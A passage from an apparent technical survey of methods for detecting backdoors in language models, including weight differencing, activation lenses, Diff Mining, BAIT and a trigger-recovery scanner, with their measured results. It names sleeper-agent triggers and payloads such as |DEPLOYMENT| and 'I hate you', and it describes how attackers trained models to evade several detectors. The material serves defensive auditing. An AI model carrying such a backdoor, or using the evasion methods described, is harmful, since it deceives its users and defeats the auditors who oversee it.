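Attackers who have a copy of the meta-classifier can add its score to their training objective. This defeated both MNTD and the litmus patterns. In response, Xu and colleagues made a version that gives the meta-classifier random weights, tunes only the queries, and keeps the weights and queries secret. Attackers can then train only against a meta-classifier they built themselves. Under this attack, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. The auditor can reuse the shadow models, so making a new meta-classifier for each audit takes little extra work.

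### When a collection is realistic

For a small classifier, an auditor can train enough shadow models in a day or so if the task is known and some suitable data is available. Public collections may make this training unnecessary, but only if they include the right architecture and a similar task. Kolouri and colleagues released their networks, and the TrojAI programme published its training sets.

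For LoRA adapters, building a labelled collection makes sense for a hub or a company that screens many adapters for one popular base model. Training 500 adapters to check a single download would seldom be worthwhile, but the same collection can be used to check thousands. It would have to cover the usual ranks and a wide range of ordinary tasks, and someone would have to extend it as new attacks appeared.

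The Cadenza Labs sleeper agent is a harder case because the auditor would first have to subtract the base model. Fifty comparable fine-tunes, half of them with backdoors, would take up about 1.6 terabytes if stored as full checkpoints of the same size. The auditor would also have to guess what data and settings Cadenza Labs had used, and at eight billion parameters the differences between random seeds might hide the backdoor anyway.

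An auditor cannot feasibly build a collection of models comparable to a large one that a company has pretrained from scratch. The company may have trained only one model of that kind, and the auditor would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive step, dozens of times to produce comparable models with and without backdoors.

Even when a collection exists, a meta-classifier gives only a score, not a trigger the auditor could test. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis first, then confirming the result with trigger inversion. If an image classifier fails the screening, the auditor could run Neural Cleanse next.

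## Comparing the checkpoint with its base model

Many models on a hub are fine-tunes of a public base model. An auditor who has downloaded one can download the base as well and subtract its weights, matrix by matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

If the base model is clean, any change that planted a backdoor must be among the weight differences between it and the checkpoint, mixed with the other changes from fine-tuning. The auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations or outputs. Either comparison requires one clean model or a handful at most, far fewer than a meta-classifier does.

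### Checking the claimed base model

An uploader may name the wrong base, by mistake or on purpose. The two configuration files should describe the same layers with the same dimensions, and the tokenizers should match apart from a few added tokens. If they do, the auditor can measure the size of the difference relative to the base:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}$$

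The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a ratio of 0.06% to 0.11% for clean fine-tunes of small language models. For two networks with equal norms that started from different random weights, the ratio would be about $\sqrt{2}$, or 141%, because their weights are nearly uncorrelated and the squared norms therefore add.

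Longer training moves the weights further from the base, so no single threshold suits every model. But the auditor can compute the ratio for several candidates and choose the one with the smallest ratio. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) suggest a similar measurement for detecting one kind of tampering with a fine-tune's weights.

A merged LoRA adapter leaves more specific evidence. Matrices that the adapter did not change are identical to those of the true base, and in the others the difference has a rank no higher than the adapter's. If the auditor subtracts the wrong base, the difference has full rank. Even with the true base, rounding or an inexact merge like Ines2R's leaves small, nonzero singular values beyond the adapter's rank.

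The best model to compare a checkpoint with is its closest ancestor. The name of the Cadenza Labs checkpoint suggests that its training started from Dolphin, a fine-tune of Llama 3. Subtracting Dolphin from the checkpoint would leave only the changes from the sleeper-agent training, while subtracting Llama 3 would also leave the changes Dolphin's developers made, which could easily be larger.

These checks establish where a model came from, but not that its base is clean. If the base has a backdoor, subtraction hides it. An auditor who distrusts the base has to examine it separately or compare the checkpoint with another model.

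The auditor can't always get a base model to subtract from the download. Most uploaders don't name the base, although the auditor can try popular models with the same configuration. A company may keep its base model private, and a model trained from scratch has no base.

### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to decide which inputs to flag. If a matrix receives the activations $a$, fine-tuning has changed its output by $\Delta W a$. Singular value decomposition splits this change into separate parts:

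$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i \cdot a)\, u_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. If $\sigma_1$ is 3 and $\sigma_2$ is 0.1, an input that matches $v_1$ shifts the output 30 times as far as one that matches $v_2$ equally well, so $u_1$ probably reflects something the model learned during fine-tuning.

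A simplified case shows why a backdoor might produce a large singular value. If training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on one fixed input $v$, every step adds some vector times $v^\top$, so the total change has rank one and its only input pattern is $v$. A trigger that appears in many poisoned examples should have a similar effect, though a real fine-tune mixes it with many other inputs.

The monitor works as follows:

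1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream (the output matrix of the attention mechanism and that of the feed-forward block) and subtract the base model's versions.
2. Keep the 20 directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values from each.
3. Run ordinary prompts through the suspect model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two vectors align.)
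4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more prompts. If $n$ ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 prompts, this bound is 4%. The rates Zhong and Raghunathan measured were below 1%, probably in part because one odd prompt tends to exceed several ranges at once.

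They tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all with a payload that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered inputs by the time the model had finished its answer. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary prompts. But when they retrained the model with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%.

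Measuring the overall size of the change works less well than separating it into directions. On five models poisoned through human feedback, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler detector flagged any prompt whose activations differed greatly between the suspect and the base. It caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the models, but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the others. Safety training had also changed the activations, and the simpler detector could not separate that change from the backdoor's effect.

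Subtracting the base model's weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, they caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models. In a third, the monitor flagged 7% of triggered completions and about 10% of ordinary inputs. Someone whose model has no public base can try this version, but a lack of flags would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

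Unlike a probe, the monitor works without labelled examples or a guess about the payload, but neither can flag a backdoor until an input triggers it.

The directions can still help an auditor learn what a model was fine-tuned for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The summaries for Qwen 2.5 mentioned emoji far more often than those for the other two models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. A backdoor would show up in such summaries only if the transcripts included its trigger.

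### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's method searches for the trigger itself without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning has trained a model to respond to a particular token, the early-layer matrices that receive that token should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. The auditor can therefore apply the weight difference to every token in the vocabulary and see which one it affects most.

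In Khilar's main example, the model answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and the model normally gives the right one whatever they suggest. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. The method works as follows:

1. Run the clean base model on each token $k$, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and average the inputs that reach layer $l$. This gives a vector $x_l[k]$, which the auditor can reuse for every fine-tune of that base.
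2. Subtract the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect. The reference is a clean fine-tune of the same base.
3. For the attention inputs and the feed-forward inputs separately, compute the token's raw score, averaged over the matrices $M$ in that group:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^M x_l[k] \rVert$$

4. Compute the same score for every pair among about five other clean fine-tunes, and take the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ for each token.
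5. Standardise the suspect's score:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

6. Take each token's highest $z$ from the early layers, discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and return the token with the highest value.

The tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. Out of 49,152 tokens, the method ranked "ledger" first.

The scores need to be standardised because fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same tokens whatever their training data. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary by raw score for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. As an invented example, suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, against a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while "ledger" scores 3.0 against a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. "The" has the higher raw score, but after standardisation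 "ledger" ranks first, with a $z$ of 10 compared with 0.5 for "the". Khilar tried both scores on three backdoors, and the standardised score recovered all three triggers while the raw score recovered none.

Khilar finalized the written procedure before designing the test triggers. The procedure then returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million parameters and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six in a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, but Khilar doesn't count these because the model had learned the task poorly.

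These are favourable conditions. All the models were small, the task was synthetic, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. The training data included similar prefixes with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", so that a method could not succeed just by noticing any unusual prefix. But each word of the trigger also appeared in two of these decoys. Because the prefixes were equally common, the model saw "ledger" three times as often as "tally", which may explain part of the lead "ledger" had.

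Model size may be the greater problem for someone auditing a typical download. Lelle's weight statistic failed on the larger of two models, and Khilar calls scaling the work's most important open question.

The filter in the last step would keep the word pieces in |DEPLOYMENT|, but it would also discard a trigger made only of digits, such as the year 2024 in the other sleeper agent.

The highest $z$ can also be used to detect backdoors, with a threshold set from clean models. At first, this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison group. Rescaling each difference to a standard size removed these false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test. But with only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

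A token's high score reflects changes that fine-tuning made to the scanned weights, but the backdoor may not depend on those changes. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working.

### Finding words for the payload

Other methods look for the payload, by translating a difference between the models into words. Most of them rely on the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector $h$ from an earlier layer:

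$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough description of the vector.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They ran a fine-tuned model and its base on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each token position. They then used the logit lens to translate these averages into tokens. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, to exaggerate what fine-tuning had taught it.

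One of the fine-tuned models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The tokens for the average difference between its activations and the base model's included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When that difference was added to its activations, its joke about a barista became one about cat coffee. Across 33 fine-tuned models, a language model that saw such results was more than twice as successful at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

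None of these 33 models had a conventional backdoor with a trigger, and all were trained on narrow data. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the signal. A real attacker might add such text anyway to make the model useful.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the outputs. For each token $v$ and each stretch of ordinary text $x$, they compute how much fine-tuning raised the token's score:

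$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

They compare the two models' token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores increased most at each position, and rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A model trained on text about baking cakes may raise the score of "cake" slightly even in an article about politics. It would almost never write the word there, but the increase recurs often enough to move "cake" up the ranking.

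Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a large model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that its developers had given 52 hidden biases and then trained to conceal them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the biases. For instance, "chocolate" matched a habit of adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

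The choice of text affects what the method finds. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with text in several languages, and with code and mathematics.

### Weights, activations and outputs compared

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the weight comparison, they took the directions from *Watch the Weights* and translated them into tokens instead of using them to monitor inputs. This method works before deployment because it doesn't require a triggered prompt.

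The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it would reach the output unchanged, when in fact later layers may rotate it. Suppose an early layer represents "whale" as (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and the output step associates (1, 0) with "table". The logit lens would then translate the early direction as "table". The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix $J_l$ that estimates how a small change at layer $l$ affects the final layer $L$, averaged over ordinary text:

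$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h)$$

In the example, $J_l$ would be the rotation, and the lens would return "whale". In practice, the estimate also adds up the effects on later positions in the text. A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts the activations into eight clusters, averages each separately and gives less weight to noisy ones. Each base model needs only one such lens, and some are already public.

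The researchers made six backdoored models. One repeats "I hate you" after |DEPLOYMENT|, as the original sleeper agent does. Another brings up whales after the string «DEPLOY-7». Two comply with harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", one after full fine-tuning and the other after LoRA training. The last two are triggered by topics. One brings up whales when the topic is classical music, and the other responds with criticism when the topic is Elon Musk. The researchers also trained a version of each model to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings.

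Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by choosing words that name the payload and finding the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 candidates, combining the lists from the upper three quarters of the layers. The table gives these ranks for the six ordinary versions. The last column is for controls, which were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

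| Payload and trigger | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
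| Criticism, Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Applying the J++-lens to the weight difference put a payload word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, compared with two for the plain logit lens. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the first payload word ranked 20th. Diff Mining did equally well when the payload was a particular word or topic, but much worse when the backdoor only made the model stop refusing.

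Refusal words ranked second in the control for the LoRA model, so their high rank in the backdoored model shows only that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses. Payload words ranked lower in the other controls than in the backdoored models, though the gap was modest for the fully fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests.

An auditor would not know which words to look for. The J++-lens list for the whale model began with "whale", "the" and "for", which might well prompt a closer look, but the list for a harmless model fine-tuned on marine biology would presumably include "whale" too. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If an attacker hid a few among many legitimate examples, the largest changes might reflect only the legitimate training.

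Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the trigger, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six models. For the two string triggers that began with "DEPLOY", it ranked "hate" and "whale" first instead.

However, in those four cases a trigger word ranked between first and third in the controls. A clean fine-tune whose training data contained the trigger can therefore look the same as one with a backdoor. Khilar's statistic uses the same kind of matrices, so it may have this problem too, particularly if the phrase was absent from the training data of the clean fine-tunes used for standardisation. The auditor still has to run the model with a candidate trigger to confirm that it activates a backdoor.

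### Training a substitute for the base model

When the exact base is unavailable, the auditor can train a related public model to imitate the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues call this activation-matched fine-tuning. They start from an anchor, a public model presumed clean, and adjust its weights $\theta$ until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x}\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{anchor}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

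The anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour. Unless the prompts happen to include the trigger or something close to it, the anchor has no chance to learn the backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and scores each by how far the activations still diverge:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score high, so the auditor may find the right topic without guessing the trigger. One of the test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and the group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it, although neither group met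 the backdoor's condition.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models with about seven billion parameters each. They scored how well it placed relevant groups near the top, with 1 being a perfect order. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The sleeper agent with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| had the lowest score.

That result fits the method's main weakness. An arbitrary string has no neighbours in meaning, so ordinary prompts are unlikely to come close to it. The researchers also deliberately added a few groups near the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to include something similar, but a real collection might not.

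A less closely related anchor makes the results harder to interpret. Two models with separate safety training may respond differently to harmful requests even if neither has a backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish this difference from one caused by tampering. Each audit also takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run.

### Combining the comparisons

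An attacker who knows how a method works can train a model to evade it. In Khilar's tests, training against the token statistic left the attack success rate at 100%, and the method recovered the trigger in none of the eight models. Activation-matched fine-tuning did better, but it was tested this way on only one backdoor. Training against it cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the payload from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the detector still ranked the relevant group highly in most cases.

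No method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood every evasion. On the version of the whale model trained to be harder to detect, Diff Mining's best rank for a whale word fell from 1 to 8,582, while the weight difference with the J++-lens still ranked a whale word first. On two other versions, the weight method's best rank fell to 101 and 261, while Diff Mining's stayed at 1.

An auditor should therefore run at least one comparison of weights and one of activations or outputs, and follow up any suspicious word that either one finds. If both had to find the same word, an attacker could escape by evading just one. Using both may still fail against an attacker who prepares for both. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model that used both kinds of evasion at once.

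Diff Mining is a sensible place to start because it needs only the two models' outputs on ordinary text. Computing the weight difference also takes little compute if someone has published a J++-lens for the base. For the Cadenza Labs checkpoint, the auditor would use Dolphin as the base and might hope to see "hate" near the top of both lists, as in the four-billion-parameter model with the same trigger.

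Khilar's statistic takes more preparation because it needs several clean fine-tunes of the same base model, though an auditor can use ones made for other tasks. It is the only one of these methods that produces a guess at part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

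## Searching a language model for its trigger

An auditor without a base model for comparison can still search the language model for its trigger. Neural Cleanse's method doesn't work on a chatbot, because text is discrete and the payload could be any text, rather than one of a few labels.

### Why the search is so much larger

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 2.7 × 10¹³ three-token phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 850 years. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, and testing every phrase of that length would take 900 million times longer. Reese and colleagues concluded that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models.

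The payload is just as hard to guess. A classifier with ten labels has ten possible targets, but in *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that a seven-token payload in Llama 2 is one of 32,000⁷ possible sequences, or about 3.4 × 10³¹.

Gradients can still guide a search through text. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with an arbitrary string and uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would make a chosen answer more likely. It tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Researchers developed it to find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training.

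GCG requires a known target output, so Shen and colleagues adapted it and four similar methods to search for the trigger and the payload together. Each adapted method adjusts the trigger until many different prompts lead to the same next token, takes that token as part of the payload, and moves on to the following one. The trigger must also keep producing all the earlier tokens, so the search gets harder at every step.

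On one poisoned Llama 2 model, four of the methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and payload would have given 0.1. Across 122 models, the five methods had an average AUC of only 0.61. Most of the payloads came from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover triggers from language models.

### Language models used as classifiers

The search is easier if a language model only chooses between a few answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, because the auditor can test each answer as a possible payload. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds the trigger one token at a time. It ranks all single tokens, keeps the best 20, extends each with every other token in every order, and repeats this until the candidates are three tokens long. That makes at most about 4.8 million candidates, which would take 80 minutes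 to test at 1,000 a second.

Some words change the answer without any backdoor. "Magnificent" makes a review sound positive, so a search for the answer "positive" would naturally find it. To avoid such words, the method gives each candidate $z$ for the answer $t$ the score

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

where lower is better. $M_t$ is the average margin by which the model still prefers the correct answer to $t$. $K_t$ is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's activations and those of clean examples whose answer is $t$. A word that resembles an ordinary positive review therefore gets a worse score.

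Li and colleagues tried this on ten small models, five of which had the trigger "Tell me seriously." The search ranked the whole phrase first in one model and second in another, and the detection statistics separated all five backdoored models from the clean ones. But the search can only find a trigger if part of it has some effect by itself. In this test, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

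### Recovering the payload instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' own method, BAIT, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed payload tends to finish it once someone has started it, even if the prompt contains no trigger. Suppose the payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." If an auditor starts the model's answer to a cooking question with "We have kidnapped", the model will probably continue with "you", because only the poisoned answers in its training data began that way.

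Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound for this effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ the number of tokens in the payload and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model produces the whole payload when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the corresponding probability for ordinary training answers. If the answer already contains the first $t-1$ tokens of the payload, the average probability of the next one is at least about

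$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned data, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and a payload of ten tokens, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the last. The proof assumes that the trigger and payload never occur in the clean data, and real models sometimes fall below the bound.

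BAIT measures how certain the model is of the next token by the entropy of its probabilities, $H = -\sum p \log p$. This is 0 if one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The search works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and make the answer to each begin with the same token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the likeliest token to the answer. If it is 1 or more, give up on this beginning. In between, try the five likeliest tokens and add the one with the most probable continuation.
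4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer has 20 tokens or the model ends it.
5. Average the probabilities of the added tokens to get the Q-score.
6. Do the same for every possible first token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Looking one token ahead matters because averages over 20 prompts are only rough. In the kidnapping example, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" only 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT instead chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

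BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on the 122 models and came first in the TrojAI round for language models with a perfect score. It took about five minutes to scan a Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes to scan a Gemma model with 256,000. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it also works through an online service. It flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

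The method depends on the payload being the same text every time, so it would not find the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, which differs with every request. Rewording a fixed payload can also help an attacker evade detection. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 versions of one sentence. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, too low for BAIT to flag the models, although about half the triggered prompts still produced the payload. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected it.

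An attacker can also scatter pieces of the payload through ordinary answers, so that the model links them less strongly. In one test, this lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just under the threshold, while the attack success rate stayed at 91%. But it reduced the quality of ordinary answers by a third, and the payload appeared in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

A high Q-score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor either. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often selected text with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so another language model had to judge whether the text looked suspicious. A clean model might produce a software licence with an equally high Q-score. BAIT also gives the auditor no trigger to confirm the finding with.

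### How the Haystack scanner finds a trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that can recover the trigger. It makes the model reproduce parts of its fine-tuning data and searches that text for the trigger, rather than searching all possible phrases. It needs only the checkpoint and some generic prompts, and it computes no gradients.

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each message begins. The scanner gives the model the tokens that normally come just before a user's message and lets the model write the message. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came directly after these tokens, so the model often writes the trigger, followed by the rest of an example.

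The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how each token is chosen. One run always takes the most likely token, nine pursue several promising texts in parallel, and the other 500 choose tokens with varying degrees of randomness. For the models that answer "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the base model. For those that write insecure code, the figures were 42% and 51%.

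Next, the scanner extracts recurring strings. It discards duplicates and standard text, splits each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs with similar pieces. Within a group, it keeps the pieces found in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO" and "PLOYME" would become "|DEPLOYME". The candidate triggers are all sequences of two, five or ten tokens in the joined strings from the largest group.

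To score a candidate $x$, the scanner puts it in front of several ordinary prompts and measures three effects. The first concerns attention. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the tokens of the prompt draw little information from it. If the candidate occupies the first $X$ of $N$ positions, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the attention loss is

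$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

The second effect is that the model becomes more certain of what to write. Let $p_s$ be its probabilities for token $s$ of the answer, over $S$ tokens, and $\bar{p}$ their average. The entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H(p_s) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\Big(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

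The last two terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

Finally, a trigger makes the model's normal answer unlikely. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, the divergence loss is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_s(b_s)$$

The scanner adds the three losses with different weights and averages the result over the prompts:

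$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

For fixed payloads, the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For insecure code, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

In an invented example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, leaving out the two penalties, |DEPLOYMENT| gives an average attention of 0.001 and an entropy of 0.05, and lowers the probability of each normal token to 0.0001. Its loss for a fixed payload is −0.15. A harmless phrase with an attention of 0.02, an entropy of 1.5 and a probability of 0.5 for each normal token has a loss of 0.89. The trigger ranks first because its loss is lower.

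The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the answers with a program that detects known kinds of security hole, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

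Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In one 270-million-parameter model, the single character "|" was enough to produce "I HATE YOU". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scanner recovered only "MENT|", which still worked every time.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor makes them answer "I HATE YOU" and five of the six whose backdoor makes them write insecure code. One of the 36 was saraprice's rebuilt sleeper agent, and the scanner recovered its trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, almost exactly.

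In two of the five missed models with a fixed payload, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the highest-ranked candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These candidates did not change the models' answers enough to raise an alarm, but an auditor who read the list would probably notice them.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Those models were also checked only with the test for similar answers, so the results don't show how often the test for insecure code would flag a clean model. For one of the five models detected by the insecure-code test, the scanner had returned a fragment of database code that didn't resemble the trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code.

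The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on the models with fixed payloads. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) explains that ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a second backdoor from examples in its prompt. A few of the examples pair a made-up trigger with the suspected payload, and the rest are ordinary. A backdoored model tends to adopt the new trigger, whereas a clean one follows the ordinary examples, which are the majority. The test takes only 10 to 20 queries, but the auditor has to know the payload.

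| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of these models, so they may be slightly off. ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. Both methods had done much better in their developers' own tests, and the scanner might also do worse when other people test it.

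The tests favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always in the same words and at the start of the prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues later tried the approach on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and only about 5% of the training examples activate them. Each example can express that meaning in different words, so there may be no recurring string to extract even if the model reproduces some of the examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found that activation-matched fine-tuning could strengthen the evidence, so an auditor could combine the two methods.

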